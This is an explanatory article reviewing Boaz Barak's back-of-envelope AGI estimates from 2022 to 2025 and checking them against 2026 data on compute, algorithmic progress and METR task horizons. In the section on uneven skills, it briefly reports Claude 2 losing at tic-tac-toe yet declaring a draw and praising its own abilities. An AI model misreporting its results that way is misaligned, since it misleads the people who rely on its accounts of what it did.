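# Boaz Barak's back-of-envelope estimates of AGI on Windows on Theory, 2022 to 2026

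## The 2022 estimate of what it would cost to scale up to AGI

Boaz Barak is a theoretical computer scientist and a professor at Harvard. Since January 2024 he has also worked on AI alignment and safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. From then on he has an interest in the subject, because his employer sells the technology whose prospects he writes about. He made the estimate in this section a year and a half before he took that job.

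Between 2022 and 2026, Barak repeatedly used rough estimates in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Windows on Theory, a blog about theoretical computer science. AGI has no agreed definition, and Barak uses the term to mean a system that does most of the jobs a person can do remotely, at an above-median human level. He multiplies a few round figures, so a result within a factor of two or three of the truth counts as a success.

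A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size. GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model in 2022, had 175 billion. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to fit the parameters to data. Inference means running the finished model, and in Barak's count one inference produces one token. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's performance and its size, data and training compute. If performance improves predictably with size, it makes sense to ask how large a model is needed for AGI and how much it would cost.

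### How large a model

Barak (2022), in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, grants for the sake of argument that "scale is all you need" and tries to work out how much scale that is. He first separates four things people mean by AGI:

1. a system that passes tests, such as the SAT, an IQ test or a Turing test;
2. a system that can work as an above-average employee in many industries, counting only remote jobs so as to leave robotics out;
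3. deployment of such systems on a scale that replaces or radically changes the work of a large fraction of people;
4. consciousness, malice or superintelligence.

Barak dismisses test-passing as "more of a 'parlor trick'". Early AI researchers wrongly expected that a chess champion would have to be generally intelligent. He finds consciousness and superintelligence too speculative for numbers, though an addendum to the post explains why he did not see a runaway AGI as a short-term existential risk. That leaves the capable remote worker, which he ties to the cost of training one system, and its mass deployment, which he ties to the cost of running it. He admits that this is generous. Self-driving cars were still not in significant use fifteen years after a Carnegie Mellon team won a government contest for them in 2007.

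He then approaches the required size, X, in four ways, one of which is based on reliability. A model that is right 95% of the time is excellent at single questions, but work is a chain of steps. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the chance of getting through 20 steps is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. Barak adds that the last few points of accuracy tend to be hard to gain, because cutting errors by a factor of k takes k^a times the resources, where a is above 1 but he does not commit to a value. Going from 95% to 99% cuts errors fivefold, so it would take more than five times the resources, or 25 times if a were 2.

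An employee also has to remember last week and last year, whereas GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, about three pages. In the standard transformer design, computation and memory grow with the square of the length of the text, so a window 100 times longer needs 10,000 times more of both. Barak loosely describes this as growth in model size, though he notes that the number of parameters need not rise. He also overestimates the added arithmetic. The quadratic growth applies only to the attention step, where the model compares each token with earlier ones, and at GPT-3's dimensions that step took under 2% of the work. Memory was a harder limit than arithmetic, which would have risen by a factor of two or three per token with a window 100 times longer.

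The evidence closest to a measurement comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks scored from 0 (trivial performance) to 100 (roughly expert). Models in 2022 scored below 20 on many of them. On one group of tasks, the score rose by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 would take fifteen tenfold increases. But Google's PaLM, with about half a trillion parameters, scored above that trend, and the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein roughly guessed that a model with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would reach expert performance on 80% of the tasks. Barak settles on an estimate of at least ten times the size of PaLM.

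Barak last considers the brain. One estimate he quotes gives it the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, 100 to 1,000 times more than the models of the time. He calls the estimate hand-wavy and sees no reason why a parameter in an artificial network should provide the same ability as one in a brain.

Barak concludes that X is at least 10 to 100, but his four routes do not clearly lead to that range. The reliability argument gives no number, the memory argument concerns compute more than size, and the BIG-bench results are compatible with any factor from 10 to 10^15, depending on the slope assumed. He seems to have chosen the range by judgment, with these considerations in mind.

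The estimate also uses X inconsistently. X starts as a multiple of the size of current models but becomes a number of trillions of parameters in the same paragraph. Ten times GPT-3 is less than 2 trillion parameters and ten times PaLM is about 5 trillion, yet the costs that follow are for 10 and 100 trillion. This changes the estimated cost considerably, because training cost grows with the square of model size.

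### What training and running it would cost

The square comes from the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, that developers should double the number of training tokens when they double the size of a model. Training a model that is X times larger costs X times more per token and uses X times more tokens, so the total cost is X^2 times higher.

Barak takes $5 million as the cost of training GPT-3, the low end of the estimates he had seen, and rounds its size to 0.1 trillion parameters. In his formula, cost grows with the square of size, so a model with 10 trillion parameters, 100 times larger, would cost 10,000 times as much, or $50 billion. A model with 100 trillion parameters would cost $5 trillion. He suggests that nobody may ever build a system that costs more than $100 billion to train (the Large Hadron Collider cost less than $5 billion). His formula reaches $100 billion at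 about 14 trillion parameters, near the bottom of his range of 10 to 100 trillion.

To estimate the running cost, Barak assumes that a transformer spends about one operation per parameter on each token. An Nvidia A100 chip did some 300 trillion operations a second and rented for about $1 an hour. In theory, a dollar would therefore buy 1,000,000/X tokens from a model with X trillion parameters. Barak rejects that figure because actual performance was much worse. Nvidia's published speed for a small model, BERT Large, scales to about 7,200/X inferences per dollar, and OpenAI charged 6 cents per 1,000 tokens for GPT-3. He settles on 10,000/X tokens per dollar and calls even this optimistic. The BERT comparison is shaky because BERT processes a whole passage, and so many tokens, in each inference, but OpenAI's pricing supports his view. For GPT-3, which he here puts at 0.2 trillion parameters,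 his formula gives 50,000 tokens per dollar, while OpenAI's customers got about 17,000.

A person speaks about 150 words a minute, or roughly 10,000 tokens an hour. At 10,000/X tokens per dollar, that costs $X an hour, which is cheap enough even at X = 100. But a worker also thinks without speaking, and a reliable system may need to make many attempts and keep the best. Barak guesses 10 to 100 attempts, which would take 100,000 to a million tokens and cost $10X to $100X an hour. That range covers only the repeated attempts, so fully counting unspoken thought would raise it.

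| Parameters | Training | Speech only, per hour | With 10 to 100 attempts, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $500 million | $1 | $10 to $100 |
| 10 trillion | $50 billion | $10 | $100 to $1,000 |
| 100 trillion | $5 trillion | $100 | $1,000 to $10,000 |

The 1-trillion row applies his formulas to a model ten times the size of his rounded GPT-3, the low end of X in its original meaning, and is not in the post itself. That model looks affordable on both counts. A link post on the forum LessWrong lists the running cost as $10 to $100 an hour. This matches only the first-pass figure for 10 and 100 trillion parameters, although the link post's writer noticed that the full sum is much higher.

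The $50 billion training estimate was probably too high even for 2022. Barak says he prices everything on current hardware, but his $5 million figure for GPT-3 comes from a 2020 training run on an older generation of chips. GPT-3 took about 3 x 10^23 operations to train, so a model that needs 10,000 times as many would take 3 x 10^27. At the A100 price he uses for inference, these would cost about $3 billion at the chip's peak speed, and perhaps two or three times as much in practice. Communication between thousands of chips, which he leaves out, would add to the cost, but $50 billion still looks like an overestimate by a factor of five or more.

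### The models of 2026

Operations are a better measure than dollars here because they do not depend on chip prices. Barak's 10-trillion-parameter model, the low end of his range, needs about 3 x 10^27 operations. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes him as saying that many took "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. Barak's low-end model would therefore need at least 30 times as many operations as most of these Claude models used.

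Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, points out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more. He assumes 3 x 10^26 for Fable 5 and guesses that the bigger model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 x 10^27. If he is right, even that model will use only half of Barak's low figure.

Models went far beyond GPT-3 without the growth in training runs that Barak's rule implied. This does not prove that 10^26 operations are enough for AGI in his sense. He was estimating the cost of a system that could hold any of the top remote jobs, and a compute figure does not show whether a 2026 model can do that.

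The main reason is algorithmic progress: better methods reach the same performance with less compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. An estimate like Barak's leaves out the experiments because it covers the cost of only one training run.

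*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. It combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and models it as C = k log F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168 across three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

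A sixfold yearly gain over the four and a half years from June 2022 to December 2026 compounds to a factor of about 3,000, which would shrink 3 x 10^27 operations to 10^24. A yearly gain of 2.1 times would be enough to get below 10^26. This lower requirement matters because the sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50, which is wide mostly because estimates of k differ among the three Llama families.

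Other work suggests that no single yearly rate exists. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two multiply, the total gain is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the estimate from frontier models. However, their largest runs used only 10^19 operations. This matters because, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones.

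A better-known forecast also went wrong on algorithmic progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute AGI would need, projected how fast the available compute would grow, and put AGI in the 2050s. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that she came close on spending and on the price of chips but put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this led her to project that effective compute (the amount of compute times the efficiency of its use) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. Her rate for algorithmic progress rested mainly on a study of image recognition, which measured how much less compute later programs needed to match a 2012 result. Gains on such an old and easy task had already slowed. When the analyst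 John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's 2023 extension of her model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Barak estimated the cost of AGI with the hardware and methods of 2022, without a rate of progress or a date. He therefore did not make Cotra's mistake, but anyone who read his estimate as a forecast would have made a larger one by assuming no progress. Cotra's 30% a year would have reduced his 3 x 10^27 operations only to about 9 x 10^26 by the end of 2026. The threefold yearly gain that Alexander reports reduces them to 2 x 10^25, well within Kaplan's limit.

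### What became of the obstacles

Barak did not think scale alone would be enough, and he listed four problems that needed new ideas. The first was to give models a long memory without making them enormously larger. Developers have largely managed this. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in a million tokens, nearly 500 times as many as GPT-3. That is still too few to hold a thorough record of a working lifetime. Barak's example of such a record, a diary of about 65,000 pages, would fill more than 40 context windows of that size.

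He also wanted a way to train models at a cost that grows nearly in proportion to their size, instead of to its square. Nobody has found such a method, but developers have partly avoided the problem with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the cost depends on the number of active parameters. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, training would take 7 x 10^25 operations, which is consistent with Kaplan's statement. In Barak's units, X is 0.45.

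Barak also worried about running out of text, and he proposed video and computer-generated simulations as substitutes. A good part of the solution turned out to be broader collection and better filtering, which improved the datasets that Patel and Han compared. But his simulations closely resemble the practice environments that developers now build for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, according to 机器之心.

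That same technique did the most to solve the problem of long tasks going "off the rails". Barak had hoped to avoid large-scale reinforcement learning, which he feared would need too many interactions to be feasible, and suggested using small verifier models to choose among a large model's outputs. Developers scaled it up anyway, training models on problems with checkable answers until the models produced long chains of reasoning before replying. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks this has probably sped up progress in general capabilities. The training also undercuts the 0.95^20 calculation, which treats every error as fatal and so doesn't apply to a model that notices a mistake and goes back.

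Figures that 机器之心 takes from Kaplan's article show how much this contributed apart from size. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored only 137. Barak had granted for the sake of argument that "scale is all you need", but that assumption did not predict later developments well.

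Barak's running-cost estimate allowed for the many tokens that long chains of reasoning use, but its price per token is now the most outdated part. The estimate implies $1,000 per million tokens for a model of 10 trillion parameters. In November 2025, Anthropic's list price for output from Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, was $25 per million. At that price, the 100,000 to one million tokens an hour that Barak allowed for a simulated worker cost $2.50 to $25, rather than the $100 to $1,000 he calculated. The text an agent reads is also charged for, often many times over, so the actual cost is higher, but it is within the range of human wages.

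He also warned that such a system would need so many chips that running many copies would be hard. That limit is real, but it is loosening faster than growth in chip supply alone would allow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

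## The 2023 argument about the shape of capability growth

Barak's 2022 estimate had no time axis. He added one in July 2023 in *The shape of AGI*, a Windows on Theory post that relies on sketched curves, or "cartoons", and a few round numbers, but he gave no date for AGI. He mainly argued that AI systems would remain "incomparable" to humans long after AGI, perhaps for longer than AGI took to arrive.

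### The straight line

His case for expecting AGI at all has two premises:

1. Capability grows with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount.
2. The compute that a fixed sum buys grows exponentially with time. Barak pictures a "moonshot investment" of hundreds of billions of dollars.

If capability is C = a + b log10(F), and the compute F grows tenfold every T years, then C grows linearly, by b/T each year, and eventually passes any threshold. Barak puts T at 5 to 10 years, even allowing for algorithmic progress. He is much less sure how compute translates into capability, and he does not know how much compute AGI needs. If AGI needed 1,000 times the compute that the budget bought in 2023, it would be 15 to 30 years away at his estimate of T.

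He allows that the line could flatten if developers hit an obstacle, such as running out of data, or curve upward once AI near the level of AGI starts designing better AI. In his baseline, self-improvement makes the line steeper but leaves it straight. AI will make research more efficient, but researchers will also have used up the easy improvements, and he thinks the two effects may balance.

The shape of the line depends on that balance, which is an assumption. The line stays straight only if effective compute grows at a constant rate. It gets steeper if the rate rises once and then holds, and it becomes a curve if the rate keeps rising as the models improve.

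### Why AI would stay incomparable to humans

Barak doesn't expect AI to go from novice level to surpassing every human at work as quickly as programs did in chess and Go. Part of his reason is that capability grows with the logarithm of model size. Moore's law should make a model twice the size affordable within two years, but even a model ten times larger has only a modest advantage.

As evidence, he compares GPT-3.5, which took about 10^23 operations to train, with GPT-4, which took about 10^25. The comparison covers benchmarks, exams, questions designed to draw out false answers, and random systems of one to four linear equations. GPT-4 was clearly better, but the two models' abilities overlapped a lot. He likens the gap to the one between a college student and a high-school student, not between a human and a chimpanzee. Two models are not enough to show that growth is logarithmic, because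 many other slowly rising curves would pass through the same two points.

He also denies that a single number can measure general intelligence, or even fitness for one job. A model at "50% human performance" is better than people at some things and much worse at others. GPT-4 scored above the median on several Advanced Placement exams, yet it lost at tic-tac-toe when told to play optimally and did not recognize the loss. Anthropic's Claude 2 also lost, but it declared a draw and praised its own abilities.

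Some skills appear suddenly, with scores at chance level until compute passes a threshold. But Barak argues that a job combines many skills with different thresholds. To illustrate, he draws five random sigmoids (S-shaped curves), and their average climbs much more gently than any one of them.

As a made-up example, suppose the success rate on each of five skills is 1/(1 + e^(-4.4(x - c))), where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and c is the value of x at which the model succeeds half the time. The values of c range from 23 to 27. The success rate on each skill rises from 10% to 90% within one tenfold increase in compute.

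| Compute | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C | Skill D | Skill E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 50% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 10^24 | 99% | 50% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 10^25 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 1% | 0% | 50% |
| 10^26 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 50% | 1% | 70% |
| 10^27 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 50% | 90% |

The average takes four tenfold increases to rise from 10% to 90%. The rise is this gradual only if the thresholds are far apart, and a new method that lowered several of them at once would make the average jump. An average also suits only a job whose tasks can go to different workers. If one task needs all five skills, the success rates multiply, as in Barak's 2022 reliability estimate, and the product is under 1% at 10^26, 49% at 10^27 and 99% at 10^28. A model could be useless at such a job for years and then become good at it quickly. That fits Barak's expectation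 of a long wait, but not his expectation of gradual growth.

### From demonstration to deployment

Because AI systems' skills are so uneven, Barak expects firms to reorganise their work around what the models do well, rather than use them as drop-in replacements for workers. He expects the gains in productivity to be large and maybe radical.

Barak cites the journalist Timothy Lee, who interviewed translators and found that AI may have held down their wage growth but had not eliminated the profession, even though Google Translate had been around since 2006. Translation was the obvious field for AI to take over, because data is plentiful and both input and output are text. Hybrid services, in which a computer drafts and a human checks, had grown rapidly, but AI still lagged behind humans on high-stakes work such as legal documents. Barak also cites James Bessen's finding that automation seems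 to have eliminated only one of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator.

His example of delay is again the self-driving car, which has to operate on roads designed for humans, alongside human drivers and pedestrians. A system that handles 90% or even 99% of cases may still be a long way from driving without supervision. Barak expects a similar delay, perhaps a decade or two, between when an AI can do 90% of a job's tasks and when it is widely used in that job. The transition may still not be smooth, since two decades is only half a working life.

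### The objection that skills compound

A commenter on the blog objected that Barak had ignored how new skills strengthen one another. Larger models learned to pick up tasks from examples, reason step by step, use tools and check their own answers, and each of these abilities raises scores on other tasks. The commenter cited MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. By the commenter's account, Jacob Steinhardt's group found in 2021 that models scored below 7% and estimated that reaching 40% would take 10^35 parameters without better algorithms. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 73% with step-by-step reasoning, self-checking and a code interpreter.

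Barak agreed that such skills would make capability rise faster than Moore's law alone, which he put at a tenfold gain every seven years, but he did not think they would change the shape of the graph. He replied that human brains, like neural networks, are very poor at calculation, which is why people invented calculating aids. In his view, growth needs a steady supply of such ideas just to stay exponential.

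In the post, cheaper compute is enough to keep the line rising, but in that reply the line rises only while researchers keep finding new methods. The reply also lets him count any single jump as a steeper slope, so only a slope that keeps getting steeper would refute him.

### How steep the line has been

Barak's slope was far too low. Moore's law alone, with a doubling every two years, gives a tenfold gain in 6.6 years, so his 5 to 10 years allowed for almost no gain from better methods. Without any improvement in chips, better models and data give a tenfold gain every 3.6 years at the 1.9-fold yearly gain implied by Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, and every 15 months at Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain. Adding Moore's law to these gains puts T, the time for a tenfold gain, between about one and two and a half years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*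 also puts the yearly gain from better methods at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could move some estimates by almost an order of magnitude.

Total training compute grew faster still, because developers also spent more. On Barak's figures, the hundredfold increase in compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken 10 to 20 years at constant spending, but OpenAI did it in about a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds that growth in compute contributed more to improving language models than better algorithms did. Higher spending made capability rise faster than a reader of Barak's graph would have expected, though it does not contradict his premise about compute per dollar.

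The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough check. In the Epoch AI data, GPT-3.5 scores 113 and GPT-4 scores 126, or about 6.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. At Barak's pace, the score would rise by roughly one point a year on a fixed budget. The best score among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year. This is close to the logarithmic prediction once spending is included, since the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Scott Alexander reports would add 6.7 points. The match is partly luck, because later versions of GPT-3.5 score up to 118 and GPT-4 also benefited from better methods.

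A steeper slope also weakens Barak's main argument, which he based on models two or four times larger. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows a hundredfold in two years, which is another step like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

### Whether the line has bent

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year. If each tenfold increase in effective compute still added 6.5 points, effective compute would have to be growing about 140-fold a year, so the old relationship probably no longer holds.

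Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether capability growth now follows a curve rather than a straight line. It fits eight kinds of trend to four measures of capability, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checks each against later data. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index), two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This looks a lot like Barak's steeper line, although some upward curves fitted individual measures about as well.

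The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks. The three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Anthropic's progress later sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated the pace since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the ECI, or 1.4 times with all developers included. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR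 found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

This bears on Barak's assumption that faster research and harder problems balance each other. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that report, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much AI must speed up researchers to double overall progress. Training compute is not growing faster, so methods must improve two to three times as fast as before. Methods depend on experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour must speed up four to nine times, the square of that figure. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which brings her guess to about ten times. On this model, AI's help has to keep growing to sustain the faster rate of progress, and has to grow faster still to bend the curve upward.

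In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, each with a roughly straight line before and after. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. In that case, each company's line has bent only once, which is still consistent with the shape Barak described.

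OpenAI's own data show a much sharper break. Pachocki (2026) released the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly the models predict text before reinforcement learning. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

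Ordinary scaling cannot easily explain that. OpenAI's figures, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop of 0.04 per tenfold increase in compute. A yearly drop of 0.156 would take nearly four tenfold increases. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and applied two years of research at once. The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) relays this worry from Toby Ord in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but doubts it.

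A sevenfold change in loss does not mean a sevenfold change in capability. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the ECI score rose from 126 to 153. He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and the shift to reasoning models, which also set o1 apart from GPT-4o. The slope has clearly risen since 2023, but the data do not yet show that it keeps rising.

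### Uneven skills in 2026

Barak was more accurate about the unevenness of AI capabilities. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A month later the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Few people who can prove a famous conjecture guess so often when they don't know the answer. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4%, so this weakness is not inherent in language models.

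Odd failures also occur in long tasks. Willison (2026) quotes a review by the developer Theo Browne, who found GPT-6.2 Astra good at managing many subagents. But two hours into building a game level, the model stopped and prompted him to say which of two obscure video file names one of its own reviewers had used.

Programming now resembles the hybrid translation services of 2023. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The 88% may partly reflect company rules about review, but human checks catch problems that automated tests miss. METR's *Notes* for March 2026 report that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written code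 changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes this division of labour at Google. The model worked unattended for 11 hours and cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40%. The engineers shipped two of its optimisations and rejected four.

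## The 2025 calculation from task horizons to economic growth

Barak's 2023 line had no unit on its vertical axis. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, from November 2025, he took a unit from METR, the length of task a model can complete, and tried to work out how its growth would affect the economy. He asks how quickly a noticeable effect would become an enormous one, for example how many years would pass between AI having added 5% to GDP in total and AI having doubled it. He does not predict when AI will start to raise growth.

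### The horizon and its doubling time

METR hires skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of well-defined tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task. A model then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the length of the task:

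p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Barak assumes a doubling time of six months for simplicity, so the horizon quadruples every year.

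He trusts this slope more than the intercept, the length of the horizon at a given date. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 26 minutes at 80%. When growth is exponential, though, dividing the horizon by a constant factor only delays the trend by a fixed time. The factor here is 5.3, or 2.4 doublings, which take about 14 months at the doubling rate Barak uses.

Barak also thinks that models succeed essentially every time on tasks below some length, and that this "100% horizon" will double at a similar rate. GPT-5's two figures imply a β of about 0.83, which puts even its 99% horizon at only roughly half a minute. At six months per doubling, that horizon would take about three and a half years to reach an hour. METR has not measured 99% horizons, because doing so would require many more very short tasks.

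Later checks mostly support Barak's preference for the slope. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so the slope also depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope would also be wrong if stronger people did the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

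Barak's six-month doubling time turned out to be conservative. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update gives recent models such as GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a work week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon in August 2025, Barak's rate would have led to a horizon of only about 20 hours.

Such long horizons are also much harder to measure. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed and timed only five of them. By May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, which left few tasks hard enough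 to show where its limit was. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, responded with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

### Whether the curve is flattening

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that a sigmoid fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a sigmoid to 15 frontier models and found that its midpoint, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. A sigmoid levels off at twice its midpoint value. At the time, the best models had horizons of about an hour and a half, so the implied ceiling was around three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15, had already reached nearly five hours.

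The good fit came partly from the method. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons dominated the result, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid also had an extra parameter, and they tested it on the same data they had used to fit it. METR objects to such fits because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

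Their second, more interesting model multiplies two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning training, and puts the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown yet. But the model explains how a series of separate breakthroughs, each of which levels off, can look like one exponential. Barak made much the same point in 2023 when he remarked on a steady supply of new ideas.

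### The messiness tax

Real work is less tidy than METR's tasks. Instructions are vague, much of the context is in other people's heads, and there is often no automatic test of whether the result is good. Barak calls the resulting loss a "messiness tax" and suggests it may multiply the horizon by a constant c below 1. If c were 1/8, the horizon on real work would lag the benchmark by three doublings, or 18 months.

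*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt that the tax is constant. Developers can train a model on a task if they know exactly what counts as a solution, so benchmarks tend to contain the tasks on which AI improves fastest. A commenter replied that in METR's original data, success was lower on messier tasks but rose at a similar rate. Barak's constant tax would produce that pattern, but another commenter pointed out that none of those tasks was very messy.

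Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tests the idea against work inside AI companies, using figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from Google. At 80% success, the same models' METR-style horizons were estimated to be 33 times as long as their horizons on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. A constant 33-fold tax would mean a delay of five doublings, or two and a half years at Barak's rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If so, the tax is rising and the slope for real work is lower. However, his benchmark figures are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured directly, and four months is a short period to estimate a slope from.

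METR's update also found that models are weaker on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But AI agents given very precise instructions have rebuilt a 16,000-line program, which METR counts as weeks of human work. The level of the horizon can therefore differ enormously between kinds of work, even at one company.

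### Skill as a logarithm

In chess, the Elo system predicts a result from the difference between two players' ratings. Barak, who credits the analogy to Jacob Hilton, treats the logarithm of a task's length as the task's rating and the logarithm of a model's horizon as the model's rating. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of completing the task. METR's formula fits this analogy because it uses t/h, which depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. On this scale, exponential growth in horizons is the straight line that Barak drew in 2023.

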